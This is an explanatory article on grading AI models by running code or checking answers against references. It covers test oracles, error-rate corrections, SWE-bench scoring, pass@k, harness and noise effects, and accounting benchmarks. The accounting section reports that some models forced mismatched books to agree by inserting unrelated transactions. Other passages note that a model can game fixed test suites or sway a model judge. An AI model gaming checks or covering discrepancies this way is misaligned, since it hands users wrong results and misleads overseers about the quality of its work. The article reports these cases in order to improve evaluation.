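# Execution-grounded evaluation: measuring AI capability by running code and checking answers

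## What it means to grade a model by running its output

Execution-grounded evaluation measures what an AI model can do by running its output, or comparing its result with a known one, and recording a pass or a fail. No person or model gives an opinion on the output at scoring time. Researchers use the method most for computer code, but it also works for calculations, bookkeeping and tasks in which a model changes database records. The common alternative is to ask a second language model whether the output is right.

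The two methods can give different results even on a very small task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes an exercise that asks for a function to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list of whole numbers, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12. Suppose a model submits a function whose loop stops one position too early, along with a tidy explanation that the code looks at every second number and sums the odd ones. The explanation describes the right method. A second model reads the code and the explanation and approves because they seem to agree. A test then calls the function with 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the function fails because it returns 6 instead of 9.

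This bug is easy to miss when reading the code because it doesn't affect the result for lists of even length, where the last position never counts. It can also go undetected in testing for the same reason. Two of the exercise's three sample lists have four numbers, and the faulty function handles both correctly. It would have passed if the tester had used only those two.

The checker (also called a "verifier" or "oracle" in papers) is the program that returns the verdict. It is often a suite of unit tests, short programs that call a function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected values. It can also compare the model's final answer with a known correct one, called the reference answer, or the database the model leaves behind with the one the task calls for. A model judge is a language model used to assess whether an output is correct or good. Hidden tests are tests that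 the model cannot see while it works and that nobody used to train it. They matter even in the toy exercise, because the three sample lists appear in the task text and a program that stored their three answers would fail only on an unseen list.

The kind of evaluation depends on how the final score is produced. In an experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model reads the code and the unit tests and predicts whether each test would pass. The model is a judge even though it can see the tests, and the experiment also ran the tests to measure how often its predictions were correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that when a model uses tools while it works, execution gives it more information, but the score may still come from matching its final answer with a reference. That paper classifies reference matching separately from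 scoring by executed outcomes. Execution-grounded evaluation in the broad sense includes both, since neither relies on an opinion.

### The test oracle

Software engineers had to work out how to judge a program by its output long before language models existed. Testing a program means running it on an input and deciding whether what it did was right. The procedure that decides is called a test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden's work of 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function from a record of inputs and observed responses to true or false. For a program that squares its input, the oracle is trivial, because the output must equal the input times itself. For most software, nobody has written down the full intended behaviour, so testers use partial oracles, such as an earlier version of the program,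 a known relation between two outputs, or the rule that a program should not crash. This shortage of oracles is called the oracle problem, and when even partial oracles are unavailable, a person has to judge the result.

Barr and colleagues also define the ground truth as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and they add that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general it cannot be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision, and the same is true of every checker in AI evaluation.

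In 2021, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to language models with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Until then, researchers had mostly compared the text of a model's program with the text of a reference solution. This works badly because many different programs can do the same job, and wrong programs often scored higher on text overlap than working ones. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced exercises with 2,294 real issues from public code repositories and used the repositories' own tests for grading. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of the issues.

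Agents that act on a customer's behalf can also be graded with an oracle. Benchmark scoring compares the final database with a prepared correct one, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes this as a test oracle in exactly the software engineer's sense. A deployed service has no prepared answer for each customer's request, so its operators use a model judge.

### Two kinds of error and the pass rate

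A false accept is a wrong output that passes, and a false reject is a correct output that fails. Papers usually call these false positives and false negatives. The faulty summing function would be a false accept if the test suite contained only four-number lists. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that would almost certainly reject a correct repair, because it required a warning in one exact wording that the task description never mentioned. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it has no false accepts and complete if it has no false rejects.

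Three quantities fix the score that an evaluator should expect to see. Let a be the true accuracy, the share of outputs that are in fact correct. Let f be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that pass, and r the false-reject rate, the share of correct outputs that fail. The measured pass rate p is then

p = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

The first term counts correct outputs that survive the check, and the second counts wrong ones that slip through. Take a = 0.6, r = 0.1 and f = 0.2, and follow 100 outputs:

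| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The pass rate is 0.62, only two points above the true accuracy, even though the checker got 14 of the 100 outputs wrong. Its errors nearly cancel here, but they would not for a much weaker or stronger model. At a true accuracy of 0.3 the same checker gives 0.41, and at 0.9 it gives 0.83. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the bias changes sign. In the notation used here, that point is a = f/(f + r), or two-thirds in this example. The score is too high below that point and too low above it. The checker also shrinks the gaps between models, because every difference in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − f − r, here 0.7. The true gap of 60 points between the weak and the strong model therefore appears as 42.

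If the error rates are known, one can run the formula backwards:

a = (p − f) / (1 − f − r)

With the numbers above, the correction gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6, the accuracy we started with. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. The correction becomes less useful as the denominator approaches zero, because it magnifies noise in the pass rate. With f = 0.5 and r = 0.4, an error of two percentage points in the pass rate becomes an error of twenty in the estimated accuracy. A judge that approves everything has f = 1 and r = 0, so the denominator is zero. The pass rate is then 1 whatever the model does, and the accuracy can't be recovered from it.

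The error rates have to be estimated from a calibration set of outputs whose correctness is already known from a more reliable method than the check under study. For a judge with f = 0.3 and r = 0.1 that passes 30% of outputs, Lee and colleagues calculate that it would take about 200 labelled examples to narrow the confidence interval for the true accuracy to less than ten points wide, even with unlimited test items.

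### What can move the error rates

The algebra is the same whoever or whatever returns the verdict. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the same relation for model judges and calls it classical. *VerifierBench* (2026) grades executable checkers for AI agents by the percentage of good cases they pass and the percentage of bad cases they fail. Its main measure is the sum of those two percentages minus 100, which equals 100 × (1 − f − r). A checker that passes everything therefore scores zero, as would a judge that approves everything.

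Judges and tests differ in what can raise or lower f. *CVeDRL* (2026) models a single unit test, which a wrong program fails only if the test reaches the faulty part of the program and the test's expected value is right. If the chance of reaching the fault is 0.5 and the chance that the expected value is right is 0.95, then f = 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 and r = 0.05. That is a poor test, though a suite of many such tests with different inputs does much better. The chance of reaching the fault is close to coverage, the amount of the required behaviour that the tests exercise. Comments in the code and explanations beside it affect neither chance. A model can still get a wrong program past a fixed suite, for instance by learning which inputs the suite uses, but only through what the program does when it runs.

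A judge's error rates depend on everything it reads, including the evaluator's instructions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gave five models correct and deliberately broken versions of the same functions and asked whether each version met its description, without running any of them. On the HumanEval problems, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rejected 26.2% of the correct functions and accepted 2.44% of the broken ones when asked for only a yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer, it rejected 58.5% of the correct functions and accepted none of the broken ones. At a true accuracy of 0.6, the formula with these rates gives a pass rate of about 45% under the first instruction and 25% under the second. This is only an illustration, since a model's own mistakes may not resemble planted bugs. The judge also reads the answer under review, so wording meant to please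 it can change the verdict even when the code stays the same.

The judge's error rates can also depend on which model's answers it is grading, so it is risky to correct one model's score with rates measured on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge. The quantity 1 − f − r was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

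Test suites have this problem too. If a suite covers the cases where most of one model's bugs occur but skips the cases where most of another's do, the second model has a higher f on that suite, which raises its score. The evaluator can address this by adding inputs, which is much easier than finding out what a judge responds to.

### Three questions people put to one score

People often use a single score to judge whether an output passed, whether it is correct, and whether the model is capable, but each judgment needs different evidence.

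Running an output produces a recorded pass or fail, and the main risk is that the verdict comes from a check that did not finish properly. *VerifierBench* counts a checker's time-outs and crashes as no valid decision, but a checker that catches its own internal error and returns a fail looks the same as one that finished its work. Getting the same verdict on a second run suggests that the procedure is consistent, but it is little evidence that the verdict is correct. Im had a model judge grade 2,160 customer-service episodes twice. The judge repeated its verdict in 98.2% of them but agreed with the final-state comparison in only 56.2%.

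An evaluator can only infer from a pass that the output is correct, and how likely that is depends partly on how often the model gets the task right. In the worked example, 54 of the 62 passing outputs are correct, so a pass raises the probability of correctness from 0.6 to 0.87. If the evaluator uses the same checker on a task that the model gets right only one time in ten, 9 correct outputs and 18 wrong ones pass out of every 100, so a passing output is correct only one time in three. Evaluators should therefore examine a rare success on a very hard task more closely than a routine one, though I suspect few do.

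A pass is even weaker evidence of capability, which extends to tasks and conditions that the evaluator did not try. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) had coding agents rebuild old software. One task involved partial differential equations, which describe heat flow and similar processes. After an audit of its own checker, the paper concluded that a pass showed that an agent could deliver a program that works against a specified interface, but not that it could solve the equations. The score may also depend on more than the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks in a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, the surrounding software that feeds the model files and carries out its commands.

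## How a coding score is produced from tests

A coding benchmark's score is the average of many pass-or-fail results, so its meaning depends on where the tests came from and the conditions in which the model worked.

### From an old bug fix to a verdict

One task in SWE-bench comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Someone reported that its function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. A developer fixed the bug and added a test that calls the function with that input and checks that it returns the right fraction. OpenAI published this task as an example of a good task because the test covers exactly the failure in the bug report.

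Fixes like this reach a project as pull requests, proposed sets of changes that the maintainers review and merge. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by taking merged pull requests apart. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other changes became the reference patch (papers call it the "gold patch"). Each part of a task has its own origin:

| Part of the task | Where it comes from | Does the model get it? |
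|---|---|---|
| Codebase | The repository as it stood just before the fix | Yes |
| Problem statement | The text of the bug report, plus comments posted before the developer's first change | Yes |
| Reference patch | The developer's changes to the program | No |
| Test patch | The developer's changes to the tests | No |
| Two lists of tests | Test runs with and without the reference patch | No |

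To make the two lists, Jimenez and colleagues ran the edited test files once without the reference patch and once with it. Tests that went from failing to passing are the fail-to-pass tests, which check the repair. Tests that passed both times are the pass-to-pass tests, which check that the repair broke nothing else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The researchers dropped a task if no test went from failing to passing or if the code would not install. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the developer had invented for the fix, because nobody else could guess its name. This filtering reduced about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks.

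Scoring a model on one task takes five steps:

1. The model reads the problem statement and the codebase and returns a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove.
2. The evaluation software starts a fresh container, an isolated environment with the right version of Python and the right libraries, and sets the repository to its state before the fix.
3. It applies the model's patch and the developer's test patch.
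4. It runs the test files and reads the result of each test from the log.
5. It marks the task as resolved if every test on both lists passed.

A model that repairs `kernS` but breaks one of the pass-to-pass tests gets the same zero as a model that returns nothing. The grading code described in SWE-bench's *Harness API* has a label for partial success, but the benchmark score counts only full success. A task counts as unresolved if the patch can't be applied or the test run exceeds its time limit. Skipping a pass-to-pass test doesn't count against the patch, but skipping a fail-to-pass test counts as a failure, since otherwise a patch could resolve the task by preventing that test from running.

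The developer wrote the tests to check one fix, but they are now used to grade every other fix a model proposes. This works for `kernS`, where any correct repair returns the same fraction. It fails for the task described earlier whose test requires one exact warning message. Auditors have since tried to measure how common such tests are. The tests can also be too lenient, because they come only from the files that the developer edited. A patch that breaks a feature tested in another file could still pass.

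### Smaller tasks and much longer ones

Function-level benchmarks such as HumanEval need a simpler setup. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, then writes the rest, and the tests call the finished function. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey, scores models in the same way on MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises. These exercises have no earlier behaviour to preserve, so they don't need a second list of tests. Unlike the tests in SWE-bench, HumanEval's were written for the exercises themselves, with no existing repair to match.

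Tasks at the other end take an agent hours. Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, grades the state of the container after the agent finishes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total. Each task chains 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, and each request starts from the code that the agent wrote for the previous one. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5.

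The agent has two to four hours for each step. When it stops or runs out of time, the evaluation software copies its workspace into a separate container that holds that step's checker. The checker rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and tests it there, so the agent can't access the grading tests while it works. Most checkers also repeat tests of behaviour from earlier steps, much as SWE-bench does with its pass-to-pass tests. The Lua tests include the language's official test suite, which existed before the benchmark and doesn't depend on how any one programmer solved the task.

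In 18 of the tasks the agent has to make existing code faster, so correct output alone isn't enough. The reward for one of these steps is

reward = correct × fast

where each factor is either 1 or 0. The first is 1 if the library's output passes the correctness check, which also covers functions that the agent sped up in earlier steps. The second is 1 if the average speedup is greater than that of the benchmark's own reference solution. The average is a geometric mean, and a function that became slower counts as unchanged. Suppose an agent makes one function eight times faster and another twice as fast, but slows a third down. The average speedup is the cube root of 8 × 2 × 1, or about 2.5. The agent earns the reward if the reference solution managed 2.3 and earns nothing if it managed 2.8. A wrong output also brings the reward to zero, however fast the code is.

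Zeng and colleagues found that in 88.2% of the optimisation steps that earned no reward, the code produced the correct output but ran too slowly. The required speed ranged from 1.2 to 37.6 times the original, so code that fails one step can be far better engineered than code that passes another.

An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the nine models tested, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. If each step had independently had a 56.8% chance of success, the model would have solved an eight-step task only about 1% of the time. It did much better than that because passes tended to follow passes. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Bad code carried forward explains some of this difference, but some tasks are also harder throughout, and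 the experiment can't separate the two causes.

### How pass@k counts several attempts

A model usually gives a different answer each time, so evaluators sometimes let it try a task more than once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues had the model make n attempts at each task, where n is larger than k, and counted the number that passed, c. They then calculated how often a random choice of k attempts out of those n would include a pass. They used this method because making only k attempts at each task and counting the tasks with at least one pass can give very different results from one run to the next.

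It is easiest to start with the failures. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one pass is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this number over all tasks. Suppose 3 out of 10 attempts pass. At k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. At k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible choices, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If fewer than k attempts failed, every choice includes a pass and the estimate is 1.

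Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased to estimate pass@5 directly from the observed pass rate, which here is 0.3 and gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. Suppose the model's true chance of passing on each attempt is also 0.3, so that the true pass@5 is 0.83. The shortcut matches the true value here because exactly three of the ten attempts passed, but another ten attempts could produce a different number of passes. Averaged over all the results that ten attempts could produce, the proper formula gives 0.83 and the shortcut gives only 0.76. The shortcut is too low on average because it treats the five attempts as if they could include the same failed attempt twice.

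The numbers of choices become very large when n is in the hundreds, and Chen and colleagues used n = 200. Programs therefore use an equivalent formula based on a product, which *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* also gives. In the example, this formula gives 1 − (1 − 5/8)(1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10), or about 0.92 again.

The formula assumes that the n attempts are independent answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases as n. A program that passes 3 of its 10 tests is incorrect, but this mistake would give it a pass@5 of 0.92.

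### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A high pass@k doesn't mean that a user can rely on the model, because someone still has to find a correct answer among the k attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that the measure amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. Their 2021 model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts and only one needed to pass. When the researchers picked one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

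The best sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each word, also depends on the measure. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right.

A separate reliability measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts at a task pass. If c of n attempts pass, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k). With 3 passes in 10 attempts, pass^k is 0.30 at k = 1 and zero at k = 5, compared with 0.92 for pass@5.

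In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured both pass@k and pass^k by running each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had screened. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, those figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, so 34.4% is a poor estimate of its chance on most individual tasks.

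Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of the tasks on an average attempt and Gemini 4 Argon solved 10.1%. Over four attempts, Gemini solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once and Fable solved 24.6%. Gemini's lead is only two tasks out of 69, so it is weak evidence that Gemini can solve more of them. But Fable's single-attempt lead had disappeared, so someone with a reliable checker and the money for four attempts would have had little reason to prefer Fable.

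### What must stay the same

Two laboratories can run the same model on the same tasks and get different scores, often because their test environments differ. SWE-bench first used a package manager to recreate each project's libraries, but results still differed between computers. *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) describes SWE-bench's later switch to containers. Containers didn't fully solve the problem, because one built today may download newer libraries than one built last year. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's build files mostly don't specify exact versions, and it published 2,290 ready-made container images so that evaluators don't have to build their own.

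Before testing a model, evaluators can run the reference patches through the same procedure, an option that SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* documents. Every reference patch should pass, so a failure suggests a problem with the environment or the tests. One clean run isn't quite enough, because some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on identical code. The median task has 52 tests. If each one independently failed by accident once in a thousand runs, a correct patch for a task that size would fail about 5% of the time. Some evaluators leave out tasks that cause trouble. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, excluded one task from a check of its own version of SWE-bench Verified because the results were repeatedly outliers on the cloud service it used.

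A correct patch can fail if a slow computer exceeds the time limit. Running too many evaluations at once slows all of them down, according to SWE-bench's documentation. The limit matters less if agents stop long before reaching it. In Multi-step SWE, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time budget.

Evaluators must also decide what the agent can access over the network. Zeng and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model itself in 56 of their 69 tasks, which stopped it from downloading a finished version of the program. Other evaluators also hide the repository's later history, because it can contain the original fix.

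### The harness can matter as much as the model

An agent is a model together with its scaffold, also called a harness. For example, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a 2026 study by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The study ran each size on 731 tasks from a harder successor to SWE-bench, using two harnesses. Terminus-2 gives the model a command line and no special tools, while Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

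| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

Switching the harness from Terminus-2 to Codex CLI raised the smallest model's score by 14.7 points and the largest model's by 4.2, which cut the largest model's lead from 13.1 points to 2.6. Someone who saw only the Terminus-2 scores might well pay for the largest model, though the Codex CLI scores suggest that the smallest is nearly as good.

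A plain harness doesn't always lower the score. With the Terminus-2 harness, CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. CAIS gave every task 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes, and other laboratories may not have done the same. The harness alone may therefore not explain differences from the reported figures.

Bjarnason and colleagues found an even larger effect. Devstral-2, a large model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal harness called nano-agent and 34.9% with another called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and 34.4% with the same two harnesses, so Devstral-2's lead was 32 points with nano-agent but only half a point with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, which may explain why it did slightly better with that harness, but not why Devstral-2 did so much worse.

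A fair comparison can use the same harness for every model, to show how well they perform with the same tools, or the harness that suits each model best, to get closer to what a customer would get. Zeng and colleagues chose something like the second method and state that their results apply to each model combined with its harness.

### How much of a difference is noise

Even with everything fixed, a score from a limited number of tasks is only an estimate. If a model solves a share p of N tasks with one attempt at each, the standard error of the score is

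√(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error of a 50% score on 500 tasks is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points to either side. At the same score, the standard error would be 3.9 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and about 1.8 points on CAIS's 731 tasks. The difference between two separate scores on CAIS's tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain the smallest GPT-5.4 model's gain of 14.7 points, but the largest model's gain of 4.2 points is less certain.

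This standard error shows how much the score would vary if the evaluator had picked other tasks of the same kind. Scores also vary when the tasks stay the same. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model choose the same words every time, didn't remove the variation. Tiny rounding differences on the servers can change one word early on, and the agent may then take a different route to a solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that published improvements are often only 2 to 3 points, which is within this spread. It also cautions that the spread must be measured again for other benchmarks and agents.

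Repeating the runs reduces this second kind of noise, but it doesn't add any tasks. Multi-step SWE has 69 tasks, and each model attempts each task four times. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so Zeng and colleagues resampled whole tasks to calculate the 95% interval around Claude Opus 5.5's score of 18.5%. The interval runs from 11.6% to 25.7%, about 7 points to either side. Treating all 276 attempts as independent would have given about 4.6 points to either side.

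Comparing two models task by task measures the difference between them more precisely than comparing their overall scores. Suppose both attempt the same 500 tasks and score around 50%, with 40 tasks solved only by the first model and 25 only by the second. The first leads by 3 points. Only these 65 tasks help show which model is better, since the models had the same result on the rest, and the standard error of the difference falls from 3.2 points to 1.6. The lead is still slightly less than two standard errors, so some doubt remains about which model is better.

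## Checking computed results: known answers, reconciled ledgers and final states

Test suites work for tasks that end in a program, but tasks that end in a number, a set of accounts or a changed database need a different kind of checker.

### Matching a final answer

The simplest checker finds the final answer in the model's response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is 1,200,000 dollars and the response ends with "revenue was therefore $1.2 million in 2025". The checker has to pick out "$1.2 million", drop the dollar sign and multiply by a million. A checker that just takes the last number in the response would compare 2025 with 1,200,000 and reject a correct answer.

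The conversion step, called normalisation, also determines which mistakes count. A checker that treats 0.175 and 17.5% as the same quantity accepts either form, even when the question asked for the other. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking the claims of financial agents, is stricter and counts an answer as wrong if it is 100 times too large because the model gave a percentage that the question didn't ask for. Either rule is defensible, but the same model can get different scores under the two.

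Most numerical checkers also allow some rounding. When Guan and colleagues label answers to questions about company reports, they accept a number within 1% or one unit of the reference. If the reference is $11,500, the 1% rule accepts anything from $11,385 to $11,615, so a calculation that left out a $100 invoice would pass. A tolerance of one cent would catch the missing invoice but also reject a sensibly rounded answer. The one-unit rule is much looser for small numbers. If the reference is 3 and the unit is a percentage point, every answer from 2 to 4 passes.

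Matching gets harder when the reference answer is a sentence. One reference answer in FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, describes a decline from 24.6% to 21.6%. A model gave this change as −3.0, but the benchmark's labels count its answer as wrong.

Evaluators often use a language model to judge answers that exact matching can't settle, so the procedure is no longer fully mechanical. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read images and video on 46 small tasks, 43 of which required an answer in a fixed format, such as an option letter or a whole number. Exact matching settled 98.03% of those answers. The other 1.97% were in the wrong format, such as a full sentence ending in "C" instead of the letter alone, and Gemini 3.6 Flash decided whether they matched the reference.

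Even if the judge got all of these wrong, the overall share of correct answers on the 43 tasks would change by at most two points. The effect on one model could be larger if that model often ignored the required format, so publishing each model's fallback rate would help.

The judge has more influence on the remaining three tasks, because it grades all of their free-text answers. These tasks contain about 3,600 of the benchmark's 33,900 questions. Counting the fallback cases as well, the judge decides roughly one question in eight. The three tasks are among the nine in the benchmark's "cognitive" category, so a lenient judge would make the models look better at reasoning without changing their perception scores.

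Hu and colleagues point out that their judge's task is easy, since it only compares a short phrase with a short reference such as "turn left". But judges can fail at easy comparisons too. Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025), in *UI-CUBE*, describe a judge in the web-browsing benchmark WebArena that accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes. A program that did the addition would have got 53 and rejected the answer. However, Cristescu and colleagues also criticise WebArena's text matching for rejecting valid alternatives, which is the problem that leads evaluators to use a judge.

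### Books that balance and are still wrong

When a result contains enough detail, a checker can reconcile it by recomputing a total from its parts, or from a second source, and requiring the two totals to agree. Bookkeeping has this kind of check built in. Each transaction changes at least two accounts by matching amounts, so a company's assets should always equal its liabilities plus its equity (the owners' share).

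Suppose a company starts with 10,000 in cash and 10,000 in equity. It pays 4,000 in cash for equipment and then sells a service for 1,500 on credit. The equipment is also an asset, so buying it doesn't change total assets. The sale adds 1,500 to what customers owe and to equity. The table compares the correct books with two wrong versions, ignoring tax and depreciation.

| | Correct | Equipment recorded as an expense | Sale left out |
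|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Equipment | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Owed by customers | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| **Total assets** | **11,500** | **7,500** | **10,000** |
| **Equity** | **11,500** | **7,500** | **10,000** |

All three versions balance, even though two of them are wrong. Correct books must balance, and the check would catch a slip in addition or a transaction that changed only one account, but it can't detect every error. The checker also needs an independent reference that covers the possible mistake. A bank statement wouldn't help here because cash is 6,000 in every column. A list of the company's equipment would expose the first error, and the sales invoice would expose the second.

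A model can also force two totals to agree. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 benchmark from the New York research team Penrose Labs that tested whether popular models could close the books of a real business. Penrose found that when the accounts didn't match, some models covered the difference with unrelated transactions.

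Suppose the bank charged the toy company a fee of 25 that nobody recorded. The books show 6,000 in cash and the bank shows 5,975. If the model finds an old payment of 25 and records it again, the two figures agree, but the books now contain two errors instead of one. The checker would have to compare individual entries with their documents to find the errors.

### Two scores for one set of accounts

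*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an accounting benchmark with an independent reference for every entry. People wrote the business scenarios, accounting policies, tax rules and document templates. A program picks a scenario, fills in the amounts and dates, and produces the paperwork, including invoices, bank statements, contracts and some irrelevant documents. It also records the same transactions in a ledger with fixed rules, which gives the correct entries and balance sheet, so nobody has to label the results by hand.

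The model receives the text of the documents, the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It must return journal entries, each citing the documents that support it, and a final balance sheet. One bundle includes a British supplier's invoice for £37,480.16, worth $49,601.24 at the exchange rate on the bill. By the time the company paid, the pound had risen and the payment cost $51,422.78. The correct entries value the materials at $49,601.24 and record the $1,821.54 difference as a loss. If a model valued the materials at the amount paid, the books would still balance, but assets and equity would both be $1,821.54 too high.

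The main test has 710 bundles covering eight industries. The documents agree in 480 of them. The other 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as an invoice that charges no tax based on an expired exemption certificate. The correct response to these is to name the contradiction and return no balance sheet.

For the 480 consistent bundles, Tumpati and colleagues calculate two scores. The reported score is the share of bundles for which the balance sheet the model writes is correct to the cent. For the replayed score, a program applies the model's journal entries to the opening balances and checks the resulting balance sheet. If a model recorded all the toy company's transactions correctly but added up the assets as 11,300, it would fail the reported score and pass the replayed one. The last column below gives the number of entries submitted as a percentage of the number expected.

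| Model | Reported score (%) | Replayed score (%) | Entries submitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 91 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5 | 54.8 | 94 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7 | 47.3 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 29.2 | 53 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3 | 30.2 | 94 |

No model reported a correct balance sheet for even half of the bundles. For four of the six, the replayed score was between 26 and 41 points higher than the reported one. These models often recorded the transactions well enough but then failed to add them up. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet in about 227 bundles, but it reported the right one in only about 32.

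The choice of score also changes the ranking. GPT-5 is the best of the six if a company uses the balance sheet as the model wrote it, but Gemini 3 Flash is better if accounting software does the adding up. These results come from a single run of each model, with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort, and newer models may well do better.

Grok-4.3 submitted only 40% as many entries as the bundles required. Its balance sheets tend to agree with its entries because both leave out the same transactions, like the missing sale in the toy ledger, so its small gap doesn't show that it worked carefully.

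The replayed score doesn't measure whether entries cite the right documents, though an auditor would probably not accept books with wrong citations even if every total were right. On a smaller set of 143 bundles, Gemini cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model had trouble telling similar documents apart.

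### What happens when the model sees the differences

Tumpati and colleagues also used the ledger to help models correct themselves. After a model answered, the program replayed the model's entries and sent the model a list of differences between the result and the balance sheet it had reported. One list showed current assets as 48,500 in the report and 51,300 in the replay. The program revealed none of the correct values, and the model could revise its answer once.

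This feedback raised the reported score by 30 to 33 points for Gemini, Qwen and Claude Haiku. It worked because many of the entries were already right. In 45 bundles, Gemini's entries produced the correct balance sheet but its report was wrong. One revision fixed 84.4% of these, while sampling three new answers and using the ledger to pick the best fixed only 28.9%.

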